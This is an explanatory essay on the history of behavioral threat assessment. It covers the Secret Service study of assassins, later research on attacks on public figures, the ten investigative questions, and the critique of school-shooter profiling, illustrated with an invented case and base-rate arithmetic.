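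Even so, Fein and Vossekuil went too far in writing that most near-lethal approachers and the great majority of assassins "were not mentally ill", which is hard to reconcile with the percentages. To say what caused an attack, the researchers also had to judge what the same person would have done without the illness. Their practical advice is better supported, because an investigator cannot tell from a diagnosis alone whether someone is preparing an attack. Meloy and Amman agree, but would still examine particular symptoms, such as a delusion of persecution that makes the person feel they must attack one particular target.

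### Isolation, grievance and the missing comparison group

Some of the other results look rather like the old profile of the assassin, and an agent who read them in 1998 might reasonably have asked why they were not a profile. About two-thirds of the subjects were socially isolated, according to the accounts the researchers had. Almost all had a history of grievances or resentments, often against a public official or figure. Most had a history of explosive, angry behavior, and many had been seriously depressed or had considered suicide.

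Social isolation is not useful for screening, partly because such attacks are rare. Suppose that a country has 200 million adults and that one in ten, or 20 million, is socially isolated. If two-thirds of the 83 subjects, about 55 people, came from that group, there would be more than 360,000 isolated people for each one who attacked or came close over almost 50 years. The population figures are invented, but no realistic ones would change the conclusion.

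Another problem is that the study had no comparison group. If one American in ten is isolated, isolation was nearly seven times as common among the attackers as among other people, but if six in ten are, it was hardly more common. Nobody can tell from the study which figure is closer to the truth. The same problem applies to grievances. *Characteristics of Lone-Wolf Violent Offenders* (McCauley, Moskalenko and Van Son, 2013) notes that grievances are common and violence is rare.

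McCauley and colleagues tried to make one comparison with the general public. They noted that 71 percent of the subjects had used weapons outside the military, whereas in national surveys 43 percent of Americans reported a gun in the house and 27 percent reported owning one. The difference may be real, but the surveys asked about guns in the home, while the study recorded any past use of weapons. The surveys also included far more women.

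The study's published results don't show whether an investigator would do better by combining traits, because they give only a total for each trait, not which people had which. McCauley and colleagues found four traits that were common both in this study and in later research on school attackers: depression, a grievance, a recent personal crisis and experience with weapons. They admitted that it was tempting to read these as a "violence profile". Depression was the least common of the four, at 44 percent, so the share of the 83 with all four could have been anywhere from zero to 44 percent.

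To find out, McCauley and colleagues asked for the individual files. The researchers replied that they did not have the files and did not know whether they still existed. Other scholars therefore can't easily recheck one of the founding studies of threat assessment or extend its analysis.

### From the idea to the attack

Findings about what the subjects had done influenced the Secret Service most. Hardly any of the attacks were impulsive. The idea usually developed over weeks or months, and sometimes years. *Preventing Assassination* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1997) reports that more than 40 percent of the subjects had been interested in assassination before they moved against their target. Some read about earlier assassins or rehearsed. Most engaged in several kinds of attack-related behavior, which for a prominent target can include studying the security and considering how to escape.

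Their motives were mostly personal. Fein and Vossekuil identified eight, including fame, revenge, attention for some problem, money and a wish to be killed by the police. Political change was another, but it was rarely the main motive except among the Puerto Rican nationalists who attacked President Truman in 1950 and members of Congress in 1954. In their 1999 paper, quoted by Good Authority, the researchers name Sirhan Sirhan, who killed Robert Kennedy, as the only lone attacker who might have had a primarily political motive. They suspected that even he mainly wanted notoriety.

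Sirhan's case also shows how hard it is to classify a motive. *American Assassins* (Meloy and Amman, 2024) emphasizes that he was a Palestinian who felt betrayed by Kennedy's support for selling fighter jets to Israel. Their earlier paper quoted him boasting that he became famous in a day. He may well have wanted both revenge and fame.

The motive helped determine the target. Fein and Vossekuil found that attackers did not necessarily hate the people they chose, and one would-be attacker said he would have voted for the man he was in jail for trying to kill. Borum told KUNC that about half of the assassins had considered more than one target. One man had focused on his governor until he heard that the vice president was coming to the area. He thought historians might give him a whole chapter because he had read that nobody had ever tried to assassinate a sitting vice president.

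An investigator who knew only whom this man disliked would have had trouble predicting where he would go. Knowing that he wanted fame and was reading about assassins would have been more useful. His case also shows why protecting one target may not end the danger, since he could move to another.

Fein and Vossekuil found that more than half of the subjects had gone through a major upset in the year before the incident, such as the end of a relationship or the loss of a job. McCauley and colleagues summarize the same research as "almost half", so the exact proportion is uncertain. Many people who never attack anyone also lose a job or a partner in any given year. But unlike a person's sex or childhood, an upset happens at a particular time, so it may help explain why someone who has been resentful for years begins to plan an attack now. An investigator can also ask how he is coping with it.

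### The limits of the evidence on behavior

The lack of a comparison group weakens the findings about behavior as much as those about traits. The 83 people were in the study because they had attacked someone or come near them with a weapon, and hardly anyone gets that far without choosing a target and making some preparations. The researchers did not examine people who had read about assassins, bought a gun and looked up a governor's schedule but then lost interest, so their data cannot show how likely someone who does those things is to attack.

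Hindsight may also have made the path to an attack look clearer than it was. Fein and Vossekuil wrote that every attack resulted from an understandable and often identifiable process. A researcher who works backward from a shooting will usually find steps that led to it. At the time, an agent would have seen only some of those steps, mixed with many irrelevant facts.

The argument for paying attention to conduct is still good, but it depends more on what an attack requires than on the statistics. Even a sociable, contented man needs a weapon and a way to get within range to shoot a governor. Preparations also connect a person with a particular target. Millions of Americans own guns and thousands attend political rallies, so neither fact means much by itself. But if a man with a grievance against the governor has bought a gun and twice followed her car home, an investigator has something specific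 to ask about and perhaps a chance to stop him.

The Secret Service concluded, according to its web page, that there was no "profile" of the assassin but that the subjects had displayed a common set of attack-related behaviors. The agency made what it calls significant policy changes in its investigations and wrote a set of questions about the subject's present conduct and circumstances. These questions became the core of threat assessment.

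### The attackers of 1995 to 2015

For their 2016 paper, J. Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist, and Molly Amman, then an agent in the FBI's Behavioral Analysis Unit, searched news reports for attacks on public figures over the next two decades. They found 56 incidents involving 58 attackers. They left out violence between partners, large terrorist attacks and people the police stopped before they got near a target.

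| | Secret Service study, 1949 to 1996 | Meloy and Amman, 1995 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 53 of 58, with the sex of 4 unknown |
| Average age | 35 | About 36 |
| Violent record | 20% had an arrest for a violent crime | 28 of the 36 with known histories had been criminally violent |
| Fame or notoriety as a motive | 38% of incidents | 1 of 43 attackers with a known motive |
| Targets in government or the courts | 68% | 38% |
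| Interviews with attackers | More than 20 | None |

Sex and average age barely changed, but criminal history and motive changed greatly. A profile based on the earlier averages might have described a man with no arrests for violence who wanted to be famous. That profile would have fitted few of the later attackers.

Some of the change probably comes from how the researchers chose their cases. The Secret Service study included only people who had selected a target for being prominent. Meloy and Amman also counted athletes whom robbers had shot or kidnapped after a night out, and robbers are likely to have criminal records. Missing information does not explain the whole difference, because almost half of the 58 would still have had a violent past even if none of the 22 attackers with unknown histories had ever been violent.

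The near disappearance of fame as a motive is less certain. Fein and Vossekuil could ask prisoners what they had wanted, but Meloy and Amman relied mostly on public reports and described their finding as only suggestive. They speculated that social media now offers an easier route to fame. They also found that more than a third of the targets knew their attacker personally, and the most common known motive was anger at a court or another part of government.

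Direct threats were again rare: only 2 of the 39 later attackers for whom information was available had threatened the target beforehand.

Meloy and Amman could not properly test the earlier findings about planning, because news reports contained too little about what the attackers had done in the preceding weeks. They also had no comparison group, and they warned readers not to use their results to predict behavior or to rate how concerning a particular person was. In 2024, after a 20-year-old shot at Donald Trump in Pennsylvania, they wrote that there was still no demographic profile of attackers. Attackers were often young men, but this had "no predictive value". The signs that investigators looked for had changed, though. Would-be attackers who might once have confided in family or friends were now more likely to reveal their plans online.

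## 1995 to 2001: an inquiry into one person's present situation

While the Secret Service study of 83 attackers and near-attackers was under way, its researchers began turning what they had learned into a procedure for investigating one person. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden published the first version in 1995. Fein and Vossekuil added ten questions in their 1998 guide for police, and Borum and colleagues explained the questions to psychologists in 1999. In 2001 Reddy and colleagues recommended the procedure to schools.

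An investigator gathers facts in five areas, uses the ten questions to weigh them, and decides whether the person under investigation, called the subject, is moving toward an attack. Three principles explain the choice of these areas and questions.

### Three principles

The first principle is that an attack results from a process of thinking and behavior that other people can understand and often detect. Reddy and colleagues point out that assessing someone's risk of violence would make no sense if attackers "just snapped", because nobody can assess a random event. A process takes time, and it may leave evidence such as a receipt or a diary entry, or cause a friend to worry.

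Borum and colleagues overstated this principle when they wrote that acts of targeted violence are neither impulsive nor spontaneous. The 1995 version had allowed that such violence could be opportunistic, and the evidence for a process came from looking back at completed cases. The principle works better as a reason to investigate, because an investigator who assumes a sudden impulse won't look for a plan that might be found in time.

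The second principle is that violence arises from the interaction of the potential attacker, past stressful events, the current situation and the target. Investigators ask how the subject has coped when life seemed unbearable. Fein and Vossekuil list four possible reactions: becoming physically ill, losing touch with reality, turning on oneself or turning on others. The current situation includes the people around the subject, who may discourage violence, approve of it or ignore the possibility. Investigators also need to know how well the subject knows the target's routine and how careful the target is. The risk can therefore fall when the target moves house, even if the subject is as angry as before.

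The third principle is that attack-related behavior is the key evidence. Borum and colleagues describe a continuum that begins with the idea of an attack. The subject may then talk about the idea or show an odd interest in someone, and later follow the target or visit the scene, perhaps with a weapon.

Fein and Vossekuil tell investigators to change their starting assumption as the behavior becomes more serious. If a man has only shown an unusual interest in a governor, they should presume he is harmless and look for facts that suggest otherwise. If he has also sought a weapon or breached security, they should presume he would attack if he had the chance and look for facts that rule it out, such as a good reason to carry a gun that day. These presumptions guide what investigators look for next and how much doubt they tolerate, but they do not establish that the man has committed a crime.

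### Five areas of information

An investigator begins with the facts that brought the subject to attention, because the person who reported them may be lying or mistaken. In one of Fein and Vossekuil's hypothetical cases, a prisoner writes a threatening letter to a judge and signs it with another prisoner's name to get the other man into trouble. In a second, an anonymous caller reports that a woman has insulted the mayor and bought a gun, but the caller may be a resentful employee who wants the police to embarrass her.

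The second area is general information about the subject. It includes identifying details, such as a photograph and an address, and background facts, such as education, jobs, marriages, past violence, psychiatric history and experience with weapons. Much of this would also interest a profiler. Fein and Vossekuil want it partly because it helps investigators find the subject again and find people who know him. They also want to know about his life now, including whether he has a stable home and job, is about to lose either, or is giving up hope.

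The remaining areas are attack-related behaviors, motives and the choice of target. Motive can show who is in danger. In an example from Borum and colleagues, an aggrieved worker might consider attacking his supervisor, a human resources manager or the head of the company, depending on what he hopes to achieve. Investigators should also ask why a subject dropped an earlier target, because he may have switched to another rather than given up on an attack. Arthur Bremer's diary suggests that he first meant to shoot President Nixon and failed to get into position during a trip to Ottawa. He then turned to Governor George Wallace, whom he shot in 1972.

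### Ten questions

The Secret Service drew the ten questions from its experience and its research on assassins. Borum and colleagues reworded them so that investigators could use them for other kinds of targeted violence.

1. Why did the subject make the statement or take the action that attracted attention? The subject may want help, revenge, publicity or trouble for somebody else. The answer helps an investigator tell an outburst from part of a plan.
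2. What has the subject told anyone about his or her intentions? Attackers seldom warn the target directly, so investigators ask relatives, friends and co-workers, and look for diaries and letters.
3. Has the subject shown an interest in targeted violence, earlier attackers, weapons, extremist groups or murder? Such an interest may reveal that the subject is considering an attack. Membership of an extremist group may not predict one, but some attackers take an ideology as permission.
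4. Has the subject engaged in attack-related behavior, or menaced, harassed or stalked anyone? This is the most direct evidence of a move from thinking to acting. If the subject has harassed people before, investigators ask what made it stop.
5. Does the subject have a mental illness with delusions, commanding voices or feelings of persecution, and has he or she acted on them? The diagnosis matters less than what the person believes and does about it. Borum and colleagues cite research on people who felt that others meant to harm them and that something was overriding their self-control. These people were about six times more likely to be assaultive than people with no mental disorder.
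6. How organized is the subject? Investigators work out what steps the attack would require and whether this person could take them.
7. Has the subject suffered a recent loss that led to desperation? Investigators also ask about suicide, because the prospect of prison may not deter someone who expects to die.
8. Do the subject's words match his or her actions? A false answer on one point casts doubt on the others.
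9. Are people who know the subject worried that he or she will act? They may have noticed a change that a stranger would miss.
10. What could make an attack more or less likely? This question looks ahead to events such as the death of a sick relative or the end of a course of treatment. Investigators can watch the subject more closely at such times, or try to help.

The 1995 report gives an example of interest in earlier attackers. In April 1993 a young man named John Salvi joined a group of anti-abortion protesters outside a doctor's home in Brookline, Massachusetts. Michael Griffin had shot dead a doctor at a Florida clinic a few weeks earlier, and Salvi told the protest's leader that Griffin was a hero. She thought Salvi was unstable and alerted a police officer. Prosecutors later charged him with killing two people at Brookline clinics in December 1994. His remark about Griffin was a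 good reason to ask the other nine questions, but it could not have justified much more, because other people who admired Griffin never shot anyone.

Fein, Vossekuil and Holden recommend evaluating the answers in two stages, without assigning points or setting a number of worrying answers that proves a person dangerous. Investigators first look for conditions and behavior consistent with an attack. They then judge whether the subject is moving toward or away from an attack, how close it is, and which thresholds he has crossed, such as breaking a court order, making a will, giving away belongings or saying that he is willing to die. Fein and Vossekuil describe the result as a conditional prediction, which states the risk that this subject will attack this target under certain circumstances.

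Without a formula, an assessment depends heavily on the person who weighs the answers, and experience may help less than one would expect. *Assessing threats of violence* describes an experiment in which 44 threat assessment professionals, 44 university students and 45 laypeople rated the importance of different pieces of information in three fictitious cases. The three groups gave very similar ratings. In a real case, however, someone must first find the information.

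### Why the subject's own account is not enough

A therapist usually works from the patient's own view of events. Reddy and colleagues contrast this with threat assessment, in which investigators check the facts against other sources. If a subject says he spent a certain day in another city, for example, Fein and Vossekuil would ask for travel and hotel receipts and look for people who saw him there.

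Subjects have reasons to lie, but even an honest one can mislead an investigator. Fein and Vossekuil warn that his account may change with his circumstances, his treatment or how desperate he feels, and that the interviewer may fail to ask about what matters most. They advise learning something about the subject before interviewing him, at home if possible, where writings or weapons may be in plain sight. A respectful interviewer will usually learn more, including from someone with delusions, and can show interest in such beliefs without pretending to share them.

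An interview can also make things worse. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden give the example of a suicidal man who is stalking his former partner. A visit from the police may convince him that he has little time left before they lock him up, and lead him to attack. In such a case, the investigator may need to protect the partner or arrange for the man's arrest or admission to a hospital.

Corroboration requires facts, and other people's opinions of the subject are a poor substitute. A detective investigating a forged check would not ask the suspect's wife whether he was likely to forge one. According to Fein and Vossekuil, it is rarely more useful to ask a relative or a psychiatrist whether the subject is "the type of person" who would attack the mayor. The question about whether people who know the subject are worried is compatible with this advice, because Borum and colleagues want investigators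 to find out exactly what caused the worry. If a sister says "He frightens me," the investigator would ask why, and might learn that he has started sleeping with a gun, which can be checked.

Checking can help the subject too. Reddy and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and warn that a school administrator who thinks a student fits a profile may overlook evidence that doesn't. A threat investigator who has decided that a man with a gun is dangerous can make the same mistake. That is a good reason to follow Fein and Vossekuil's advice and search for an innocent explanation, particularly when the case looks bad.

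### One employee on three dates

Ray Dolan is an invented bus mechanic. He is white and 35, lives alone, and keeps to himself at work, so he fits the 1990s profile of the "violent employee". In February his company dismissed him because his supervisor, Linda Pruitt, reported that he had signed for a brake inspection he never carried out. Dolan insists he did the work and that she lied. A panel will hear his final appeal on April 24.

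On March 6 another mechanic tells the company that Dolan said Pruitt "has no idea what's coming". An investigator opens a case, asks the ten questions, and returns to them on April 14 and June 2.

| | March 6 | April 14 | June 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the profile | White man, 35, solitary | White man, 35, solitary | White man, 35, solitary |
| 1. Reason for the remark or action | Says he meant documents for the hearing | Says he parked in Pruitt's street to visit a friend | Says he had meant to kill himself outside her house |
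| 2. Statements about intentions | The remark to the mechanic | Told his sister he won't need his tools after the 24th | None that anyone reports |
| 3. Interest in violence | None that anyone knows of | His sister saw articles about a workplace shooting on his table | None that anyone knows of |
| 4. Attack-related behavior | None; has owned a deer rifle for ten years | Bought a pistol on April 9; parked near Pruitt's house on two evenings | None since April; the police hold both guns |
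| 5. Delusions or voices | None | None | None; receives treatment for depression |
| 6. Ability to plan | Good | Good | Good |
| 7. Loss and desperation | Lost his job but has applied for another | A garage turned him down; he gave away his tools | Lost his appeal but has started a new job |
| 8. Words and actions | His union representative has the documents | No friend lives there; the range where he says he shoots has no record of him | His clinic and new employer confirm what he says |
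| 9. Worry among those who know him | His sister is not worried | His sister fears for him and for Pruitt | His sister sees him weekly and is less worried |
| 10. What could change the risk | The hearing | The hearing, in ten days | Losing the new job or leaving treatment |

In March the remark sounds like a threat, but Dolan's explanation holds up when the investigator checks it with his union representative. Dolan could plan an attack, but nothing suggests that he is planning one. The investigator concludes that he isn't moving toward violence and arranges to review the case again before the hearing. Borum and colleagues use a nearly identical situation, a volatile employee whose final appeal is approaching, as an example of when closer scrutiny is needed.

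By April 14, new facts have made several unremarkable ones worrying. Dolan's skill at planning now makes an attack more likely to succeed. Buying a pistol would mean little if he were a regular at the range, but he bought this one while he was watching Pruitt's house, and he has lied about both. A wish to kill himself would explain the pistol and the gift of his tools, but not the two evenings he spent in her street. The investigator now presumes that he would attack if he could, and finds nothing that rules it out. The company calls the police, who warn Pruitt and go to see Dolan the same day.

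By June the panel has upheld the dismissal, and Dolan still says that Pruitt lied. Losing the appeal is a serious new loss, but the other answers suggest that he is not at his most dangerous. Nobody can verify what he now says he intended in April, but the investigator can confirm that Dolan attends his clinic, goes to work and no longer has the guns. The investigator judges the risk to be far lower than in April. It is still somewhat higher than in March, because Dolan has now shown that he may prepare for violence when he is desperate.

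Comparing Dolan with the profile would have produced the same result on all three dates, so he would have looked as dangerous in March, when he was collecting documents, as in April.

The invented case is easier than many real ones because people kept telling the investigator what they had seen. If Dolan's sister had said nothing and nobody had noticed his van, the file on April 14 would still have contained only the reassuring answers from March.

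### Is threat assessment deductive?

Reddy and colleagues called threat assessment "deductive" because it works mainly from the facts of the case, and they called profiles, checklists of risk factors and statistical formulas "inductive". They took these terms from Brent Turvey, a writer on crime scene profiling, who used them to distinguish two ways of profiling. According to a review of his textbook *Criminal Profiling*, he objected to inductive profiles, which depend on broad generalizations or statistics, and preferred to reason from the physical evidence in the case. A later chapter, *Induction and deduction in criminal profiling* (2009), similarly accepts generalizations as a source of hypotheses but not as the basis for a final description of the offender. If some profiling is deductive, the term cannot distinguish threat assessment from profiling.

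The word does not describe threat assessment accurately either, since even in April Dolan may only have wanted to frighten Pruitt. The investigator has chosen the explanation that best fits the evidence, as a doctor does with a patient's symptoms, and that explanation could be wrong.

A more basic objection is that threat assessment relies on generalizations too, since the ten questions came partly from research on past attackers. Borum and colleagues also used group statistics to explain why particular delusions matter. An investigator keeps generalizing after choosing the questions, though perhaps without putting the generalizations into words. Dolan's conduct in April is alarming because people who plan to argue their case at a hearing hardly ever buy a pistol, watch the supervisor's house and then lie about it.

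Philosophers and legal scholars have had much the same argument about evidence in court. Liu and Liang (2020) discuss the objection that supposedly individualized evidence can rely on generalizations as much as statistical evidence does. A listener who hears one person call another "sweetie" infers that they are a couple only because people who talk like that usually are. They quote the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who wrote that "what appears to be an individualized analysis is simply an aggregate of stereotypes".

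Some invented figures show how much of this objection is right. Suppose that one dismissed employee in 100,000 attacks a supervisor. Half of these attackers are solitary white men in their mid-30s, and so is one harmless employee in 20. Learning that Dolan fits this description raises the estimated chance of an attack about tenfold, to roughly 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that half of the attackers buy a gun, watch the supervisor's home and lie about it, while only one harmless employee in 10,000 does all of this. Learning only that Dolan has done so multiplies the original odds by 5,000, which raises the estimated chance from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 20.

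The calculation is the same for the traits and the conduct, but conduct is much stronger evidence in this example because harmless people so rarely behave that way. Nobody knows the real figures, and the Secret Service study could not provide them because it had no comparison group. Later research has supported some of the generalizations more than others. NCITE (2024), a counterterrorism research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, reports that many other studies have replicated the early findings, mainly the finding that attackers tend to reveal their intentions beforehand.

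The objection shows that threat assessment relies on generalizations too, but it still differs from profiling in an important way, which is the kind of fact that decides the case. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026), a paper about criminal trials, grants that all evidence relies on generalizations and that none can identify a culprit with certainty. It argues that evidence can still be specific to a case, and that profiling evidence, which is not, does nothing to prove guilt. That last claim would be too strong for prevention, where a trait such as being male does change the odds slightly, but the idea of case-specific evidence is still useful. If Dolan was planning to attack Pruitt, the plan would explain why he bought the pistol and parked in her street, but not why he was 35, white and solitary, since he would have been all of those things without a plan.

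A profile that included changeable items, such as a recent loss, would give results that varied from month to month. But a profile that counted losses might have rated Dolan most dangerous in June, after he had lost both his job and his appeal, although the danger had peaked in April. Evidence about conduct can also have an innocent explanation. If the shooting range had confirmed that Dolan practiced there every week, the pistol would have worried the investigator much less. No explanation could stop Dolan from matching the profile, because he was a solitary white man of 35.

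## 1999 to 2002: school shootings and the case against a shooter profile

On April 20, 1999, two students at Columbine High School in Colorado killed 12 other students and a teacher. There had been attacks at several American schools in the previous two years, and the news coverage made them seem far more common than they were. Reddy and colleagues cite a count of 296 stories about Columbine on the three main television networks. They also cite estimates that, over the three most recent school years, a child's odds of dying at school by homicide or suicide were no greater than one in a million.

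School officials came under pressure to find the next attacker among their students, and police officers, psychologists and software vendors offered them methods for doing so. The Secret Service's researchers argued that none of these methods was suitable for preventing planned attacks. They also began to study school attackers much as they had studied assassins.

### Profiles, checklists and computer programs

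In September 1999 the FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin, a magazine for police officers, published lessons from representatives of six schools where shootings had occurred. *School Violence* (Band and Harpold, 1999) included a box headed "Offender Profile". Education Week (1999) listed some of the characteristics: trouble with parents, dislike of popular students, an upsetting event such as a failed romance, and listening to songs that encourage violence. An introduction included the caveat that these signs by themselves might not describe a violent student. Kevin Dwyer, the president of the National Association of School Psychologists, was still alarmed, because many of the characteristics were "so common among youngsters".

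Reddy and colleagues objected that the profile covered six shootings when other researchers had found nearly 40, and that Band and Harpold did not discuss whether the six were typical. One characteristic in the profile was that the attackers showed no remorse afterward. A school could not observe this before an attack, and several attackers had shown considerable remorse when the Secret Service interviewed them.

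A few months earlier, McGee and DeBernardo (1999), in *The Classroom Avenger*, had drawn a composite of the attacker from shootings between 1993 and 1998. He was typically a healthy white boy of 15, from a blue-collar or middle-class family that was often troubled, who wanted revenge after a punishment or a rejection. They called the composite "subjective and impressionistic" and admitted that it relied partly on unconfirmed accounts.

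The composite was wrong about some of its own cases. McGee and DeBernardo described all the attackers as white males, but Reddy and colleagues pointed out that one was African American, one was Hispanic and one was half Native Alaskan. The selection of cases also skewed the composite. According to the National Academies, McGee and DeBernardo picked 12 shootings they considered "nontraditional", and they associated traditional ones with gangs, inner-city problems and minority or ethnic status. A composite based on that selection would describe mostly white boys, regardless of who committed school shootings in general. Holmes and Holmes (1999), in *School Shootings*, likewise reported that all the killers in the episodes they studied were white males.

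Schools could also use checklists. The Departments of Education and Justice had published a list of warning signs in 1998, with Dwyer as its lead author, and the police chiefs' and psychologists' associations followed with their own in 1999. Reddy and colleagues distinguish warning signs, which may be only rules of thumb, from risk factors, which research has linked to an outcome. The Education Department said that its list was meant to show which students needed help and was not a profile, but other psychologists had observed that schools often ignored such cautions. A counselor who has read the caution can still count how many items a worrying student matches.

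Computer programs further reduced the counselor's role in the decision. Some makers claimed that their programs compared a student with thousands of known cases. Reddy and colleagues replied that there had never been nearly that many school attacks, so the programs must have been comparing the student with people who had done something else. They also described a 1991 experiment in which experts and novices used a computer system that gave flawed answers. The users were quite satisfied, and only one noticed the basic flaw. A principal who knew a student well might similarly trust a score more than their own knowledge of the student.

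Richard Riley, the secretary of education, publicly opposed profiling in April 2000. Reddy and colleagues quote him from the *Washington Post* as saying that schools "simply cannot put student behaviors into a formula" to find the right response. Two years earlier, in a letter introducing the government's list of warning signs, he and Attorney General Janet Reno had already written about the harm of labeling children too readily.

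### The FBI report of 2000

The FBI rejected profiling in *The School Shooter*, a year after its magazine had printed a profile. Mary Ellen O'Toole, a supervisory special agent, based the report on the bureau's experience with threats, a review of 18 attacks and foiled plots, and a conference of 160 people in July 1999. Staff from all 18 schools attended, including someone from each who had known the attacker or would-be attacker.

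O'Toole wrote that a profile of the school shooter and a checklist for spotting the next one "do not exist". No research had identified traits that reliably distinguished school attackers from other students. She also argued that nobody can reliably pick out the very few people who become violent when a great many have the same risk factors.

O'Toole's procedure begins only after a student has made a threat. An assessor rates the threat as low, medium or high, mainly by how direct, detailed and plausible it is. A student who writes that he will shoot the principal at eight the next morning, when the principal is alone in his office, has named a victim, a time and a place. If he adds that he has a 9mm pistol, the threat is clearly high. Absurd details do not raise the rating, as when a student promises to detonate hundreds of pounds of plutonium in the auditorium at lunchtime.

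The assessor then examines the student's personality, family, school and social life. O'Toole listed 46 items across these four areas, 28 of them under personality. A few concern a possible plan, such as revealing violent intentions to friends or spending unusual amounts of time practicing with guns. Many others, including inappropriate humor, hidden low self-esteem and strong opinions on subjects the student knows little about, would fit many students at any high school.

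O'Toole's instructions for using the list are hard to reconcile. She wrote that no one or two traits should carry more weight than the others, which would make a cruel joke count as much as target practice, yet she called leaked intentions one of the most important clues. She also denied that any "magical" number of traits identified a dangerous student, but told assessors to look for problems on a majority of the items in each area.

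Used that way, the list is a profile with a loose threshold, although assessors apply it only to students who have made threats. That restriction helps a good deal because those students are more likely to attack than the average student. But the rating still depends partly on how closely a student resembles the profile, so two students who had made the same threat and the same preparations could receive different ratings because one was cynical and had indulgent parents.

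According to Portner, some school officials welcomed any help, while others feared that schools would use the report's recommendations irresponsibly. Police in New Bedford, Massachusetts, apparently read the report as a profile when they investigated a plot to attack a school there in 2001. In HealthDay's *CDC Profiles School Killers*, Lieutenant Richard Spirlet recalls that investigators were "quite astonished" at how well one suspect matched what he took to be an FBI profile. But police learned of the plot through one of the alleged plotters, a girl who had discussed it with a teacher she had befriended, not by looking for people who matched a profile. Spirlet thought they would probably not have uncovered it in time without her.

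### A test that is right 99 percent of the time

Some invented figures show why rare attacks are hard to predict. Suppose that 10 of a country's 50 million students will attack their schools, and that a test for future attackers has 99 percent sensitivity and specificity, far better than any real test of future violence. The government could give the test to every student, or only to 1,000 students reported for planning an attack. Assume for now that all 10 future attackers are among the 1,000.

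| | All 50 million students | 1,000 reported students |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers | 10 | 10 |
| Attackers whom the test flags | About 10 | About 10 |
| Harmless students whom the test flags | About 500,000 | About 10 |
| Chance that a flagged student is an attacker | About 1 in 50,000 | About 1 in 2 |

The test is equally accurate in both cases, wrongly flagging one harmless student in 100, but the whole country has nearly 50 million harmless students and the smaller group has 990. Police who acted on the national results would have to investigate half a million families to find 10 attackers. Accuracy of 99 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because declaring every student in the country harmless would produce only 10 errors.

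A rule from probability theory gives the result for any group and any piece of evidence:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Odds compare the chance that a statement is true with the chance that it is false. If a group has one attacker for every 99 harmless students, the odds that a given member is an attacker are 1 to 99. Prior odds are the odds before a new piece of evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is the probability of finding that evidence if the student is an attacker divided by the probability of finding it if the student is harmless. For a flag from this test, the ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.01, or 99.

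For a student chosen at random, the prior odds are about 1 to 5 million, and multiplying by 99 raises them to about 1 to 50,000. For a reported student, the prior odds are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99, and multiplying by 99 gives even odds.

In the second calculation, the odds were 1 to 5 million before the report and 1 to 99 after it, so the report had a likelihood ratio of about 50,000, roughly 500 times that of the test. The report was such strong evidence because somebody had reported every attacker but only about one in 50,000 harmless students. A trait is usually much weaker evidence. If all attackers are boys and half of all students are boys, being a boy has a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise the same starting odds only to 1 to 2.5 million.

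A specific report therefore changes the problem, but false positives remain. If a government had all 1,000 reported students expelled, 990 of them would be harmless. Even among the students the test flags, half are harmless.

The example also optimistically assumes that somebody reports every attacker. If only two of the 10 attackers were among the 1,000 reported students, a flagged student would have about a one in six chance of being an attacker, and the other eight attackers would never take the test.

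The calculation also makes the too favorable assumption that the test works as well on reported students as on everyone else. A harmless boy who has joked about a bomb looks more like an attacker than most of his classmates, so the test would probably make more mistakes about him. If it wrongly flagged one in five of the harmless students in the reported group, and that group still included all 10 attackers, only about one flagged student in 21 would be an attacker.

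Investigators can also count the same evidence twice. If the test flags the boy because of the joke that led to the report, multiplying the prior odds by 99 is a mistake, because they already reflect the joke. Investigators need a further fact, such as whether he has bought the materials for a bomb.

The same arithmetic applies to other methods. An investigator who asked the Secret Service's ten questions about all 50 million students would also get many false positives. Threat assessment does better mainly because investigators start with a report about a particular student and then look for facts that are rare in harmless cases.

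### Missed attackers, resemblance and stigma

In 2001, Reddy and colleagues objected to profiles partly because of false positives, but they also worried about attackers who, like Sara Jane Moore, do not fit the profile. Once a student has passed a screening, people are unlikely to look into that student further.

Their psychological argument begins with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people often judge how likely something is by how typical it looks. A profile encourages this habit by describing a typical attacker. The administrator who worried about a black trench coat had made this mistake. They also suggested that evaluators start by assuming a student does not fit the profile, to counter people's tendency to look for confirmation.

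Critics of profiling were also concerned about students' rights. Labeling a harmless student as dangerous may damage his reputation and treat him unfairly, and they expected schools to apply the label more often to students who differed from the majority in race, appearance or sexuality. In a 2000 survey by *Time* and the Discovery Channel, 60 percent of students disapproved of profiling in schools. A badly run threat assessment can also label students unfairly.

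### Formulas and structured judgment

Structured professional judgment was harder to dismiss because Reddy and colleagues considered it best practice for general aggression. An evaluator using it to estimate the probability of violence may start with the base rate for similar people and adjust it for known risk factors. But Reddy and colleagues argued that the base rate for school attacks is so low that the final estimate would be low even for a student with every known risk factor.

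The likelihood ratio shows that this is only partly right. Ordinary risk factors for violence, such as earlier fights, are so common among harmless students that they would leave the estimate close to zero. But strong evidence can produce a high estimate even from a low starting point. Hardly any harmless student acquires a weapon and also tells friends to avoid the library at a certain time, so an evaluator who learned of both could start from the base rate and still conclude the danger was serious.

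Reddy and colleagues made a stronger argument when they objected that nobody had yet established the risk factors for school attacks. Most research on violence concerned criminals and psychiatric patients, and school attackers might differ from both. Standard psychological tests mainly screen for mental disorders, and no study had linked their results to school attacks.

The same lack of research was a problem for formulas, and the paper added that attacks were too rare for an equation ever to be accurate enough. That is true of a formula that schools apply to all their students, but "ever" is too strong, because attackers would be much less rare among students whom somebody has already reported. The difficulty with a formula for reported students is collecting data on enough attacks to build it and then on enough new ones to test it.

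| Objection | Could better research remove it? |
|---|---|
| Most students who fit a profile are harmless. | Hardly, if schools screen everyone. Any realistic test of a very rare event has this problem. |
| Profiles miss attackers who do not fit. | Partly. A larger sample would correct some errors, but attackers would still vary. |
| The existing profiles use few cases and contain mistakes. | Yes. |
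| Evaluators do not know which factors to assess. | Yes, if researchers compare attackers with other students. |
| No valid formula exists. | Perhaps for reported students, although the small number of attacks makes it very difficult. |
| Experts do not agree on rules for a computer program. | Yes. |
| People rely on resemblance and look for confirmation. | No, but training and a second opinion may help. |
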